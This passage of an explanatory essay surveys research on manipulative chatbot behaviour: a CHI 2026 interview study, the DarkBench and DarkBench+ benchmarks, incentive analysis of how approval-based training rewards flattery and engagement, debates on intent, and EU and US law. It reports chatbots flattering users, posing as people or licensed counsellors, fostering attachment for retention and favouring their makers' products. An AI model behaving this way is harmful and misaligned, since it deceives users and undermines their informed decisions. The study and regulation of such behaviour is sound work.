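In a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction, Shi and colleagues asked people to judge such patterns. They developed 11 types from earlier research and 482 recorded incidents involving chatbots or language models. For each type, they wrote a short scenario with two replies, one with the pattern and one without. They then interviewed 34 people over Zoom and asked whether anything in either reply seemed manipulative or deceptive. The invitation to the study hadn't mentioned manipulation.

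Nearly everyone objected to the obvious cases. Thirty-one of the 34 recognised the pattern when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexual with a 14-year-old, and as many did when a chatbot answered a question about sleep by listing products to buy. Only 19 recognised needless length, and 17 recognised excessive flattery.

The paper's overall figures are inconsistent. It reports that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average person recognised about 7.5 of the 11 (68%). The interviewers explained each pattern to people who hadn't spotted it, so the higher figure may include some who agreed only afterwards. The lower figure is safer to cite, but it is probably still higher than the rate in daily life, where nobody asks people to look for manipulation.

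The interviews help explain why people saw some patterns as ordinary help. Many expected a chatbot to be nice, so praise seemed like good manners. Long answers seemed thorough. Some wanted only the answer and ignored how the chatbot delivered it. Others trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One participant would have believed a flattering estimate of her intelligence "without any real specific evidence". Another found it "heart-warming" when the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, then felt deceived after reading a more careful reply.

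In 57 of the 310 cases (18%), participants recognised the pattern but still preferred the manipulative reply. One said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". This complicates any test based on harm to the user's own aims, because a person can have two aims at once, such as feeling encouraged and hearing the truth.

Participants also disagreed about whom to blame. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it produced a doubtful list of academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. One participant thought the company's disclaimer put it in "a grey area".

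These answers show how users reason but don't establish who is responsible. All the participants were between 19 and 29, and many studied computing or design. Each pattern appeared in only one scenario, so the study can't separate the general effect of flattery from the effect of one flattering guess about someone's IQ.

### DarkBench and its successor

Interviews are too slow to compare dozens of models. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, automated the job with 660 prompts in six categories. The categories, with the average share of replies that showed each pattern, were:

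| Category | What counts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person or other non-chatbot | 35% |
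| Brand bias | Favouring its maker's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The researchers gave each prompt once to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the replies. The rate averaged 48% across the categories, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

The 48% comes from prompts that Kran and colleagues wrote to provoke the patterns, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary replies that manipulate people. They also tested the models without the private system prompts that companies use in their products, and Kirgis and colleagues found that a model can behave very differently in the chat interface.

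Some categories also don't fit the idea of manipulation well. A model that writes misinformation on request may harm other people, but it is doing what its user asked. A summary that changes the original meaning may be a plain mistake. Kran and colleagues nevertheless conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products. The scores can't establish that, since a model might recommend ChatGPT because the text it learned from mentioned ChatGPT more than any rival.

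*DarkBench+*, a larger test by Liu, Jing and colleagues in 2026, used 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English on nearly 40 models. It kept the six categories and added two for all models: exploiting a user's lack of knowledge, and evading the substance of a question. Two more covered misleading displays of reasoning. The average rate of these behaviors was about 28% in both languages. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 12% in English with its thinking mode on, and Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest, 44%. The user retention category still averaged above 70%.

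The drop in the average rate from 48% to 28% doesn't show that models improved, because the prompts, categories and judges changed between the tests. Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model whose weights don't change, scored 61% in the first test and about 31% in the second. Within each test, though, the models faced the same prompts, and the large gaps between them show that a high rate is not inevitable for language models.

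### When nobody designed the pattern

Someone has to design a misleading button on a website, but a chatbot can become manipulative without anyone deciding that it should. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A model trained on human writing can learn to imitate the manipulation in it, and a model trained to increase people's approval, clicks or viewing time can learn to manipulate them if that raises those measures.

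They suggest looking for *incentives* by drawing a diagram of what the system can affect and what its training rewards. The system has an incentive to change a user's behaviour if a path runs from its actions, through that behaviour, to the reward:

flattering reply → user clicks thumbs-up → reward

closing offer → user sends another message → reward

According to OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, training rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the first path existed. The second path exists only if the reward depends on how many messages people send or how much time they spend. A company could also create it by accident if it tests several versions of a model and releases the one people use most.

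Showing that the model learned the behaviour requires checking its replies, because a path alone doesn't prove it. Even without a path, the model may have copied the behaviour from human text.

Carroll and colleagues also say that an AI system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts this definition to distinguish systematic patterns of manipulation from chance ones. The definition is hard to apply because researchers can't easily establish what a language model foresees. It also doesn't settle the company's responsibility, though Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

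Many philosophers think manipulation requires intent. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) reports that Robert Noggle's influential definition covers only acts in which an agent *intentionally* influences someone's attitudes. Without such a requirement, the word can come to cover almost any bad outcome, including accidents. Joshi and colleagues judge patterns from the user's side, regardless of intent, and include hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes confidently. A made-up date in a history answer misleads the user, but it usually serves nobody's purpose, so "error" describes it better.

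The opposing view is that responsibility should depend on what a design does and who can change it. A user flattered into a bad decision is no better off if the flattery was an accident of training. If intent were essential, a company could also protect itself by not investigating its chatbot's behaviour. Shi and colleagues leave intent out of their definition partly because outsiders often can't tell whether a behaviour was designed. They still hold the company accountable, since a model can't be held responsible for what it does.

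Some positions fall in between. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that a manipulator need only intend the result and be reckless about how to get it. Klenk first defined manipulation as careless influence, but *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces carelessness with indifference, because "careless" suggested lazy people rather than cunning ones. On this account, the manipulator chooses a method because it works, not because it helps the other person see reasons. That describes training on approval ratings rather well, because the ratings reward replies that please, whether or not they inform. The drawback is that much ordinary advertising would also count as manipulation, and a cheerful greeting might too if a company chose it because customers liked it.

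An analyst can use both main views because they answer different questions. A habit's effects determine whether it misleads users or gets around their judgement, while the company's blame depends on what it knew, what it could have found out and what it did next. A company that trains a flattering model by accident may have been negligent in its testing. If it then measures the flattery, has a practical way to reduce it and keeps it because people return more often, it has chosen the flattery, however the habit began. By this standard, OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing its April 2025 update within days, but also some blame for releasing it despite its testers' doubts.

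It is also easier to show that a company could change a chatbot's habit than to show that it intended the habit. Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between platforms point to design choices, even where no one chose a particular reply. The benchmark results support this argument. If one company's model shows a pattern a quarter as often as a rival's on the same prompts, the rival can't easily claim that the pattern is inevitable.

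### What the law requires

Legal definitions of manipulative design are usually narrower than researchers'. Joshi and colleagues note that American consumer law deals with unfair and deceptive practices that get people to give up something valuable, such as money or data. Design researchers also count psychological harms that build up slowly, which may fall outside the law.

| Law | Whom it covers | What must be proved |
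|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; a serious loss of the ability to make an informed decision; a decision the person would not otherwise have made; and actual or reasonably likely significant harm |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | An interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their free and informed decisions |
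| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | A breach of a specific duty; a person who sues must also have suffered an injury because of it |

*The EU AI Act.* The ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025. It covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, although the word "purposefully" in the same article seems to require intent. The Act's introductory text adds that the provider need not have intended the significant harm. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission also accepted that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. A company therefore can't rely on the defence that nobody designed the pattern. Significant harm is harder to prove. A closing offer that takes up ten minutes of someone's time would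 fall far short of it, while a companion chatbot that talks a distressed user out of seeking help might qualify.

*The Digital Services Act.* Article 25 doesn't require significant harm, but it may not apply to most chatbots. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which a private conversation with a model doesn't do. A service where people publish chatbot characters or share chats in a public feed is more likely to count as a platform, at least for those features. Classifying a chatbot's web search as a search engine would not bring it under Article 25, which applies only to platforms.

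The article also excludes practices that EU data-protection or unfair-commercial-practices law already covers. A consent switch that is on by default therefore falls mainly under data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a clear affirmative act for consent, so a pre-ticked box does not count. A complainant would have to show that the company relied on consent, because the regulation allows other legal grounds for using data.

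California's companion-chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, mostly avoids the word "manipulative" and lists duties instead. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A dated screen recording can show whether a notice appeared, without proof of how it affected anyone's reasoning. These duties are clear, but they don't cover many design patterns. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision.

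*Other states.* Governors signed 16 state chatbot bills in 2026. Children and companionship have been a main concern of state policymakers, and *AI Chatbots* (2026), a supplementary report from Virginia's technology commission (JCOTS), is about both. These laws don't share a single standard of proof. Anyone using one of them has to check whether the law's definition covers the product, which duty the company may have broken, and whether users can sue or only the state can. A record of the screen is enough to show that a required notice was missing, but showing that a chatbot broke a rule against prolonging a child's emotional attachment would take evidence of how it behaves over many conversations.

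Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policy.

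The safety allegation covers both what the company told the public and how the chatbot behaved. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. Many state laws don't require proof that the company meant to mislead, though intent can affect the penalty. A claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death or injury is harder to prove, because the state or family would have to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in the person's life.

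Lawsuits can also produce evidence that researchers rarely get. If these cases proceed, the states can demand internal messages, test results and records of why OpenAI chose one version of a model over another.
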